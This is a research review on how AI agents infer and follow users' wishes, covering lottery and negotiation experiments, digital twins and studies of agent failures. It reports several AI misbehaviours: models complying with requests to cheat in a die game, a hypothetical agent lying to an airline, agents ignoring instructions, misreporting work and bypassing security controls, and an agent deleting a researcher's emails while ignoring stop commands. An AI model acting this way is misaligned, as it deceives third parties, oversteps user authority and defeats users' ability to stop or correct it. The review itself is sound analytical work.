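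Stopping the agent needs the same care. If the traveller presses "stop", the system has to revoke the agent's credentials, cancel pending requests and notify any other agents working on the task. It should then tell her which purchases have already gone through, so she knows which airline to call.

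## Whether people can tell an agent what they want

Supporters of declared purposes think a person can state what matters to her, at least if a form asks the right questions. If they are right, an agent with her written instructions should choose about as well as one that has studied her behaviour. Supporters of inference expect her to leave out much of what she cares about, as the traveller left out layovers, so they predict an agent that has seen her choices will do better. Researchers have tested parts of this disagreement in experiments involving lotteries, a used car and a die.

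### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang ran the most direct test, in which the same people both described and showed their preferences. They recruited US adults online between February and April 2026. Of the 296 people who finished, they excluded six whose instructions contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text into the instruction box, leaving 267.

1. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times. A lottery here is a set of possible payments with their probabilities. The screen also showed summary figures, such as the average payment.
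2. The participant wrote a prompt, telling an AI agent how to choose for them in similar lotteries. They could look back at their 13 choices and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt.
3. They decided whether an agent acting for them should get their choices or their prompt.
4. They made 13 new choices, without knowing that these would be the test of the agents.

Ellis and Huang then set up two agents for each participant, both running Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one agent the 13 old choices and the other the prompt, and had each predict the 13 new choices.

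The payment scheme gave people a reason to take every step seriously. Each participant received $5 for finishing, plus the result of one lottery that the researchers drew from four sets of 13 decisions. Two sets came from the two agents, the third from whichever agent the participant had picked, and the fourth from the participant's own new choices. Someone who wrote a careless prompt therefore risked receiving the result of a lottery they would have turned down.

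| What the prediction was based on | New choices matched | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two easy choices | 68% | 8.8 |
| The participant's prompt | 71% | 9.2 |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| All 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model | 75% | 9.8 |

The agent did three percentage points better with past choices than with the prompt, a difference too consistent to be due to chance. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt if they were informative. Two choices where one lottery was clearly better gave the agent little information, because almost everyone makes the same choice.

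In the first row of the table, an agent that knew nothing about a participant still matched 65% of the choices, so most of the success of both methods came from what people have in common. The prompt added six percentage points to that, and the choices added nine.

### What people left out of their prompts

The prompts that Claude wrote help explain the gap. Claude saw the same instructions and the same 13 choices as the participant, and its prompts predicted the new choices about as well as the original 13 did. The information can therefore be put into words, but the participants left too much of it out. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. They used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did.

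AI-written descriptions are not always better, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts matched only 71% of choices, no better than the participants' own. GPT-5.4 matched 74% when it used Claude's prompts.

Results also varied widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (figures are rounded). Observation helped most with people whose choices violated the standard economic theory of risk. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and many people now switch to the $45. (The probabilities are from the experiment and the dollar amounts are invented.) Under the theory, nobody should switch. If someone who does switch writes "I prefer the safe option," an agent following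 that instruction will get the second choice wrong, even though the instruction correctly describes the first.

Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per participant. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of about four points for the agent given the prompt and under three for the agent given the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with many reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still show in their choices.

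Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that did better for them, which is not reliably above the 50% expected by chance. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistake was in their expectations. Some of this may be bad luck, because with only 13 questions, a single unpredictable answer can decide which agent counts as better. Still, a company that asks its users whether they would rather write instructions or be observed will often get an answer that doesn't serve them. It could instead hold back a few of each user's past choices and check which method predicts them better.

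A system that uses both methods has to decide which to follow when they conflict. When the prompt and the choices conflicted, an agent given both followed the prompt 67% of the time if it ran on Claude, but only 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think differences in training may explain this. For the woman who keeps buying clothes despite writing that she wants to shop less, the choice of model could determine whether the agent gives more weight to her message or her purchases, and she would have no way of knowing.

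### How far the lottery result reaches

The three-point gap is small, less than half a question out of 13. It is good evidence that people's written instructions are incomplete, but not that a company should stop asking for them.

It is also unclear whether the gap would be larger or smaller for flights. Most of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones, which helps an agent that has seen the old ones. A traveller's past flights may be a weaker guide, because her next trip may have a different purpose and someone else may have paid for the last one. On the other hand, a lottery has only payments and probabilities, whereas a flight has a price, duration, refund policy, connections and visa rules, so she could forget to mention much more.

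A more basic problem is that Ellis and Huang treat the new choices as the truth about what people want. If a participant wrote a sensible rule and then broke it through inattention, the agent that followed the rule lost a point. This matters most for people with many reversals, for whom past choices had their greatest advantage. Some of them might stand by both choices, but others might be embarrassed by the inconsistency once someone pointed it out, and for them the prompt could be the better guide to an informed preference. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when words and choices differ, for instance because of a weakness for immediate rewards.

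### One goal, many sets of instructions

People's tastes in lotteries differ, so when a prompt works badly, the person may have described their tastes poorly, or those tastes may be hard to predict. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) removed this ambiguity by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would bargain over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between the two agents would divide $4,000. At a price of $19,500, for example, the buyer gained $2,500 and the seller $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

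Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer agent and one for a seller agent, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting them. Their bonus depended on how much their agents gained. Since everyone had the same goal and the same facts, one might expect the agents to get similar results, apart from some variation due to randomness in the model.

*Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas, reports that differences between the people who wrote the instructions explained 73% of the variation in results. Measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17% of the variation, and differences between the prompts explained 63%. Switching to another AI model made little difference.

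The agents' results also varied at least as much as those of people who bargained with each other directly. An even split of the money was the most common result among human pairs. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated shoppers, puts the share of even splits at about 35% among people and 14% among agents. The gap between men's and women's results reversed when agents did the bargaining, although the agents had no information about who had written their instructions.

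Imas and his co-authors use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal, and they expect it to become a new source of inequality. If two travellers use the same agent to book the same trip, the one who thinks to mention refunds and connections may get a much better ticket.

This experiment is weaker evidence about whether people can say what they want, because the instructions had to contain a bargaining strategy as well as a goal. A participant might have told the agent exactly what to do and been wrong about what works. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes something like this in an international contest where participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Those participants needed better advice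 about negotiating, because an agent that understood them perfectly would still have lost them money.

In Bronevetsky's summary of the car experiment, the bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, and the good ones explain the strategy and overall goals. This is a concern for anyone who relies on mandates, because a mandate consists mostly of such boundaries. They can stop an agent from paying $22,500 for the car but don't help it get the car for $19,000.

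### Instructions that leave something out on purpose

People may also leave out a wish because they would rather not be seen to have it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents in total, while reporting only sixes earned 60.

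Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple computer program report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it. The researchers ran the experiment first with 597 people and then with 801 who could choose whether to use the program. The results were almost the same.

| How the participant acted | What cheating involved | Honest participants |
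|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | Entering false numbers | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | Writing, for example, "if the roll is 2, report 6" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | Picking examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | Turning it away from "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The dial had seven positions and only one counted as honest, so a participant who chose a middle setting as a compromise counted as a partial cheat. The 15% figure therefore probably makes participants look more dishonest than they were. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers themselves, so the counting method can't fully explain them.

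Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only asked for a good result and the program chose how to get it. The explanation fits the choices people made but lacks direct support. When the researchers asked participants about their moral feelings, they found no clear pattern in the answers.

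Vagueness alone doesn't always increase cheating. In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked. By their own account, about 25% of these instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for a little cheating. Hints may explain some of the difference. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

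When participants asked the agent to cheat fully in the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human helpers complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests in this game and a similar one about taxes, even though they lost money by refusing. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message, was the most effective way to reduce the models' compliance. General reminders about fairness were much less effective for every model except GPT-4. All four models are now old, so these figures may not hold for current agents. The findings about the dial and the example data don't depend on any language model, because those experiments used much simpler programs.

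### What an agent should do with such a wish

Suppose the traveller is stuck with the non-refundable ticket and tells her agent, "Get my money back, whatever it takes." The agent emails the airline, falsely claiming that her mother has died, and the airline refunds the ticket. She is pleased, but she would never have written that email. An agent that learns only from her satisfaction would conclude that she wants it to lie for her.

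She had not thought about the layover, but she may have preferred not to be asked about the lie. An agent that is good at reading unspoken wishes will detect both her dislike of layovers and her willingness to profit from a lie. The die game suggests that many people are willing to profit from a lie when someone else can do the unpleasant part.

It isn't clear that she really wants the lie. The researchers randomly assigned people to the four versions of the first experiment, so those who used the dial were probably no less honest by nature than those who reported in person. Yet about 85% of the people who used the dial turned it away from accuracy, while only 5% of those who reported in person cheated. Most people in this game would apparently accept money from a lie but not tell it themselves. In Frankfurt's terms, an agent that acts on the hint may be serving a desire that its user would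 reject if she had to face it.

An agent can therefore infer from a few bookings that a traveller prefers short layovers, but it should not infer permission to deceive someone. If it sees no honest way to reach a goal, it should say so. Asking "Shall I tell the airline that your mother has died?" would at least make the traveller take responsibility for the lie, and the difference between the rules and the dial suggests that fewer people would agree to it. None of the four main studies tested such a question. Even if she agreed, the email would still be unacceptable because it would deceive the airline.

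Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret them. This is a problem for those who want agents to infer people's wishes from their examples or choices. Teaching by example worked slightly better than writing instructions in the lottery experiment, but in the die game half the participants who taught by example picked dishonest examples. In a separate study, people who chose an agent by looking at its past reports preferred dishonest agents. An agent can learn more from a user's choices than from a prompt, including things the user would have been ashamed to write.

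### An experiment with real bookings

The three sets of experiments suggest that written instructions are a useful but incomplete source of information. People leave out things they could have said, some far more than others, and they can't reliably tell whether their instructions will serve them well. The form of the instruction also affects what they ask for. An explicit rule makes a user answerable for what she requests, which is an advantage of declared purposes even where past choices predict better.

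None of the experiments tested the main purpose of a mandate, which is to rule out bad results. People may well be good at naming a price they won't exceed but bad at explaining how they would choose among the flights under that price. If so, a system should ask for limits in writing and learn the rest from behaviour. Nobody has yet shown this for purchases people make with their own money.

An experiment with real bookings could test how well people can tell an agent what they want. Researchers would recruit people who were about to pay for a trip and assign them at random to four groups. The first group would write instructions for the agent in their own words. The second would fill in a form with standard questions about travel time, refunds and visas. The third would share past bookings, and the fourth would share past bookings and then correct a description that the agent had drafted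 from them. Each agent would search the same flights and propose one ticket. The traveller would see it beside the alternatives before paying, say whether she wanted it, and answer again after the trip. Researchers could use the second answer to check whether her choice at the time of booking was a reliable measure of what she wanted.

Parts of this design already exist. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) presents a negotiation test bed that separates three kinds of user input: initial guidance, consultation along the way, and consent to the final deal. However, the user is simulated. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees traded real goods through agents that had first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Instructions about how hard to bargain had little effect on the results.

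The booking experiment would have to be large because the mistakes that matter most are rare. If written instructions led to a disastrous ticket in 2% of bookings and past choices led to one in 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 bookings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Digital twins would be much cheaper to recruit than travellers, but could replace them only if the twins made the same choices the travellers would.

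## Whether a model of a person can stand in for the person

If a digital twin gave the same answers as the traveller, her agent could ask it whether she would accept a 29-hour journey and buy the ticket while she slept. Supporters of inference could then leave most decisions to a learned profile. But if the twin only gives the answer most people would give, the agent learns little about her and still has to ask her.

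### What accuracy would have to mean

The simplest measure is the share of questions that the twin and the person answer the same way. That share is hard to interpret without two comparisons.

Two comparisons help in interpreting how accurately a digital twin predicts a person's answers. The first is with the person's own consistency. People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, so a twin that misses some of their answers isn't necessarily at fault. The second is with a generic model that knows nothing about the person. If nine out of ten people would refuse a 58-hour journey, a model that always predicts a refusal is right 90% of the time. The profile's contribution is the difference between the twin's score and the generic model's.

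### Two-hour interviews and the 85 per cent figure

The best-known study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life story, family and views on social issues. To make each person's twin, the researchers gave the full transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to answer as that person would. The participants and their twins then completed the same questionnaires and economic games, and the participants repeated them two weeks later.

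The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. Park and colleagues divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the twin matched}}{\text{share of answers the person repeated}}$$

Suppose the traveller answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If her twin matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. In the study, the twins matched an average of 68.85% of the participants' original answers, and the participants themselves matched 81.25%, which also gives 0.85. The "85 per cent" in accounts of this study is therefore the normalised accuracy, and the twins got almost a third of the answers wrong.

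Twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. In the example, such a twin would match about 57 answers, so a two-hour interview adds about 11 matches per 100 answers. In the economic games, which participants played for real money, twins given interviews made errors about as large as those made by twins given only the demographic facts.

### The Funhouse Mirrors study

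Well-known surveys and experiments may appear in a model's training data, which would make a digital twin look more accurate than it is. To avoid this, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 mostly new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 1,784 people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They gave each person's earlier answers to GPT-4.1 and compared the twin's responses with the person's on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

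Accuracy in this study depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one of six possible steps, so its accuracy is 83%. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others to a question had twins that also answered higher than other twins. It is 0 if there is no such link and 1 if the link is perfect.

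| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| A generic model | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| A model with answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

All those answers made the twins only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the generic model. The gain over the demographic facts was small enough that it could be due to chance.

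The correlation improved more, so the profiles did help tell people apart. That is useful to a researcher who wants to know which customers are most likely to buy something, but less useful to a single user. Peng and colleagues give an example in which two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still one point off.

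Peng and colleagues also identified five distortions. The last column below suggests how each could affect an agent.

| Distortion | What they found | Possible effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to their own human's | It books what it would book for anyone |
| Stereotyping | Twins were closer still to twins with only demographic facts | It books what it expects of someone her age |
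| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes | Poorer users get a worse agent |
| Ideological bias | Twins were more trusting of other people and minded online targeting less | It shares her data more readily than she would |
| Hyper-rationality | Twins tended to know the right answer when people did not | It assumes she knows about a fee she has never heard of |

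### How a high score can hide a poor twin

Suppose a travel company asks 100 customers whether they would take the 58-hour journey to save $60, and 90 say no. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is 90% accurate, though it is wrong about all ten customers who would go. Another model correctly predicts "yes" for five of those ten but wrongly predicts it for six others. Its predictions are more informative about individual customers, but its accuracy is lower, at 89%.

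Published results have the same problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares language models' predictions from four research projects, including the one by Peng and colleagues, with the simple rule of guessing the average answer that other people gave to the question. The rule uses no information about the person, but it beat the models in all four cases, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. An agent seldom has other people's answers to the exact question it faces, though a large travel company's booking records might come close.

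Ahn and colleagues then split each answer into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer} + \text{general tendency} + \text{specific taste} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose people rate a ten-hour layover at 30 out of 100 on average. The traveller rates everything slightly low, which takes off 5 points. She particularly hates layovers, which takes off another 15, and she is in a good mood that day, which adds 4. Her rating is 14.

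Ahn and colleagues measured these parts using data from 2,057 people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Specific tastes accounted for 55% of the variation around the average answers, noise for 39% and general tendencies for 6%. The twins captured about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the specific tastes. A person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of the specific tastes.

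A profile describes someone in general, and people's tastes often have little to do with one another. A personality test won't reveal that someone likes jazz more than most people do, or cilantro less. The twins did much better when the profile was related to the question. They captured about a quarter of the specific tastes on ten questions about support for government policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions about other things. For the flight, one question about layovers might therefore help the agent more than 500 questions about the traveller's personality.

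The twins did contain some personal information. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the twins' predictions to other people in the same study, the weak link between predictions and people's answers almost disappeared. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of whether models can infer personality from a person's writing, also reports low average errors from models that mostly made similar predictions for everyone.

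### Results from 2026

The difficulty remains with newer models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins on word associations, decisions, personality questionnaires and free writing, using models that included DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. On 17 decision tasks, the models averaged 68% to 72% accuracy. But most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce.

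The researchers conclude that digital twins are most useful "within validated boundaries", meaning the traits, tasks and kinds of conclusion already checked against human data. A company that has shown its twins can predict seat choices still has no evidence that they can choose insurance. The type of information given to a twin mattered more than the amount. For personality questions, a twin given only the most relevant facts did nearly as well as one given all of them.

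In a hypothetical vaccine decision, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Zhang and Ma give figures for five models, and with those models between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused. Medical agents that relied on these twins would have accepted the vaccine for many people who didn't want it.

The most favourable new evidence comes from a revised version of the interview study, in which Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and gave the twins the participants' survey answers as well as the interviews. Among 200 participants, these twins matched their own person's answers on 73% of the questions and a generic model's answers on 64%. The participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with the generic model more often than with the person. Detailed information can therefore overcome the first of the five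 distortions, at least on a survey of attitudes.

The twins had an advantage in this test because they had been given the person's answers to other questions in the same survey. In the money games, none of the twins predicted people's choices more closely than a guess of the average choice would. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

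Other results are less favourable. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that twins can reproduce an experiment's average result while revealing little about who differs from the average. Newer models and richer profiles improved some measures but did not reliably let researchers question fewer people.

The polling organisation Pew Research Center used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a twin of each respondent in three of its US surveys. The largest survey had a sample of 6,700 people (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points (Pew Research Center, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026).

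This comparison of groups sets a minimum for the twins' errors, but it does not directly show how often each twin matched its own human. In one survey, 25% of adults had heard a lot about data centres, while only 3% of the twins gave that answer, so at least 22% of the twins must have answered differently from the person they represented. Many of the worst errors concerned current events, which suggests that a profile soon becomes outdated on matters people are still making up their minds about.

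These results suggest that a twin works best when its profile contains something close to the question. The same was true of the agents that Ellis and Huang tested, which used old lottery choices to predict very similar new ones. A traveller's agent would probably predict her next flight to Washington better than her first choice of a care home for her mother.

### Twelve people who helped write their own agents

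People might make their agents more accurate by correcting them. The 12 participants in Fell's energy study, published in July 2026, corrected their agents, and the study also compared each participant's answers with the agent's on five new scenarios.

The agents' answers ranged from almost complete disagreement with some participants to full agreement with others. In only one case, one side strongly supported what the other strongly opposed. The agents did best on questions where the participants mostly agreed with one another, so the personal descriptions contributed little to their success there.

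The mistakes also followed a pattern. The agents never answered "neither", as some participants did, and they chose "strongly" much more often than people did. One scenario involved a proposal to slow electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its human took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the human against. The participants worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents mostly considered the benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had to guess.

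Corrections sometimes made an agent less accurate. One participant opposed a social tariff, a cheaper energy rate for struggling households, and the researcher's procedure added this to the description of the participant's agent. In the later survey, the agent opposed another proposal that involved a social tariff, but the participant was neutral.

Even so, ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, though they had not seen how it did on the new scenarios. In the interview, they had usually corrected the agent until it gave a good answer, so most finished with a success. Fell also suggests that people tend to see vague, flattering descriptions as personal and to value things they have helped to make. He warns that these influences together form an "overtrust engine".

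Some participants even moved towards their agent's view. One wanted the social tariff to encourage people to use power at certain times. After the agent pointed out that struggling households might find this hard, the participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have helped the participant reach a better-informed view, but persuading someone is different from predicting what they wanted, and researchers can't tell which happened from a satisfaction survey.

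The study cannot show how common such overtrust is. Participants also answered each new scenario only once, so some of the disagreement may reflect their own inconsistency about an unfamiliar subject. A company could reduce overtrust by testing each agent on questions its user has not discussed with it, and showing the user the results before she gives it any authority.

### What a twin may do without asking

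The evidence supports using a twin for work that the person will check or can undo. The twin can draft a reply for the traveller to edit, choose which five flights to show her first, or book a refundable seat. It can also help the agent decide what to ask her, since a wrong guess then means only that she gets an unnecessary question.

The evidence does not support letting a person's twin buy a non-refundable ticket, accept a job or consent to treatment on their behalf. By the earlier calculation, an agent needs to be 97.5% sure of the traveller's wishes before it buys the ticket without asking. The best twins in the revised interview study matched 73% of survey answers. That figure doesn't directly apply to flights, because some flight choices are much easier to predict than attitudes, but the agent would still need to identify which of its predictions are safe to act on. Park and colleagues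 cite earlier work suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use can predict their later behaviour accurately, with a confidence that matches how often it is right. But Fell's agents sounded certain even when the people they represented were undecided.

Even an agent's suggestions can get worse when it has a profile of the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes an agent that recommended a $91 economy ticket when it had no information about the user. With access to the user's inbox, it found three emails about finance, inferred that the user would pay more and recommended a $601 business-class ticket. Nobody had told it to consider the user's wealth. The user could still refuse, but the mistake would be obvious only if the screen also showed the $91 ticket.

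None of these studies tested twins on the decisions where a mistake would matter most. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the interview study by Park and colleagues the strongest evidence available, but notes that the study covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks and does not follow people over a long period. The money games had real but small stakes.

A better test would recruit people facing an important decision, such as whether to accept a job in another city or which of two treatments to have. Before each person decided, the twin would record a prediction and a confidence level. Researchers would compare its prediction with the person's actual decision, and with predictions made by a generic model, by a partner or close friend, and from the choices of other people in the same position. They would also ask each person to predict their own decision a month before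 making it, because a twin that is no more accurate than that prediction adds nothing to a written instruction. They would weight errors by how harmful they are, since wrongly accepting surgery is worse than wrongly postponing it.

The researchers would have to ask again some months later whether the person stood by the decision. They would also have to hide the twin's prediction from the person until they had decided, because some of Fell's participants changed their minds after reading what their agent had said.

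## Whether people notice when an agent departs from their wishes

A user can refuse a bad purchase, withdraw an agent's authority or claim compensation only if she knows that something is wrong. The traveller would certainly find out about the 58-hour journey, but perhaps not until she was stuck at the connecting airport. By then the airline would have her money, and it could be too late for a remedy. If a commission had led her agent to buy the $860 ticket, she might never learn that there was one for $700.

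### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. The researchers searched the posts for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. For example, an agent might fix a piece of code but also rewrite files nobody mentioned. Being unable to fix the code doesn't count. The researchers drew up 23 categories of failure, and a language model then sorted the posts into them, finding 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

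| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected procedure, such as an approved plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

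The second row does not mean that agents ignore 13% of their instructions. To calculate that rate, the researchers would need to know how many instructions agents received, including those they followed, but people rarely post about agents that follow instructions.

The shares also depend on what people notice. Suppose agents ignore an instruction 1,000 times and falsely report a finished job 1,000 times. If users notice 900 of the ignored instructions but only 100 of the false reports, and write a post about one in ten of the failures they notice, Reddit will have 90 posts about the first problem and 10 about the second. A reader would conclude that the first problem is nine times as common as the second, when they are equally common.

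Most of the largest communities were about programming, so the figures may not apply to agents that shop or send messages. In a check against human readers, the model that did the sorting was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

Even changes over time are hard to interpret. Over the 18 months, the share of reports about agents not following instructions, plans or procedures fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents that wasted resources or failed to stop when they should have rose. Agents may have become better at following instructions. But the shares add up to 100%, so the first could also have fallen just because there were more reports of the second kind.

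### Failures that seem serious and hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people, most of whom used agents very often. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories, said whether they had experienced each kind, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

Participants expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The failures they considered both serious and hard to notice included taking a serious step without asking, getting around a security control, and misreporting completed work. They rated needless questions among the least serious failures, with an average of 1.93 out of 5.

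These ratings are opinions about noticing, since nobody in the survey had to find a failure. The same people gave both ratings, so some may have called a failure serious because they imagined it going unnoticed. The result is a good reason to test whether people detect the worst failures, but it doesn't show how often they miss them.

The answers about past experience have a similar weakness. Only one of the 14 people asked about agents exposing private information reported that it had happened to them. Such leaks may be rare, or people whose agents leaked something may never have found out. Participants who reported a failure also rated it as easier to notice than those who did not, as would be expected if people who missed a failure answered that it had never happened to them.

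People also forget failures they noticed. When the survey began by asking for an example from their own experience, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery and apologies at that point, but 13 of the 16 participants who later read about this behaviour said they had experienced it. A company that asks customers whether their agents have failed them will therefore hear about only some of the cases they could recognise.

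### Regret over an email that was good enough

Users notice some departures as soon as they see the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

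| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least with the email and had by far the strongest wish to approve it. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, in which the students accepted the quality of the agent's work but objected to it acting without their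 approval.

One of the students had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still wanted a chance to review it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". A program comparing the agent's action with the instruction would have found nothing wrong. But the student gave the instruction before the text existed, just as the traveller approved a price and a route before seeing any flights.

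By comparison, few students wanted the agent to ask first when it checked the assignment file, even though a mistake there could lower a student's grade. The agent only identified the file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control mainly over acts that they can't undo and that other people will see. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

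The sample was small and unusual. All the students studied at Virginia Tech and had used ChatGPT. They did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account, and they used a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without showing them first. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so doubts about its quality may explain part of the drop in trust. Pochampally and colleagues think real emails would have provoked a stronger reaction, which is plausible, but they have not tested it.

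In the schedule task, the agent saved a file in the student's folder as well as answering in the chat, and eight of the 20 students said this had surprised them. The other 12 may have missed the file, expected it or not minded it. An extra file does little harm, but an agent could also delete or share a file with as little notice.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had OpenClaw look through her inbox. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive and to do nothing until she said so, according to her posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive without asking.

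She noticed as it happened because the agent announced its next step in the chat. *When AI agents misfire*, in The Indian Express, describes her screenshots, which include the message "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". She told the agent several times to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post, so she had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes there. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the post has had close to 10 million views.

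Yue blames compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation becomes too long for a language model to handle at once. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this step, and she says the summary left out her instruction to wait. The news reports rely on her own posts, not on an independent investigation.

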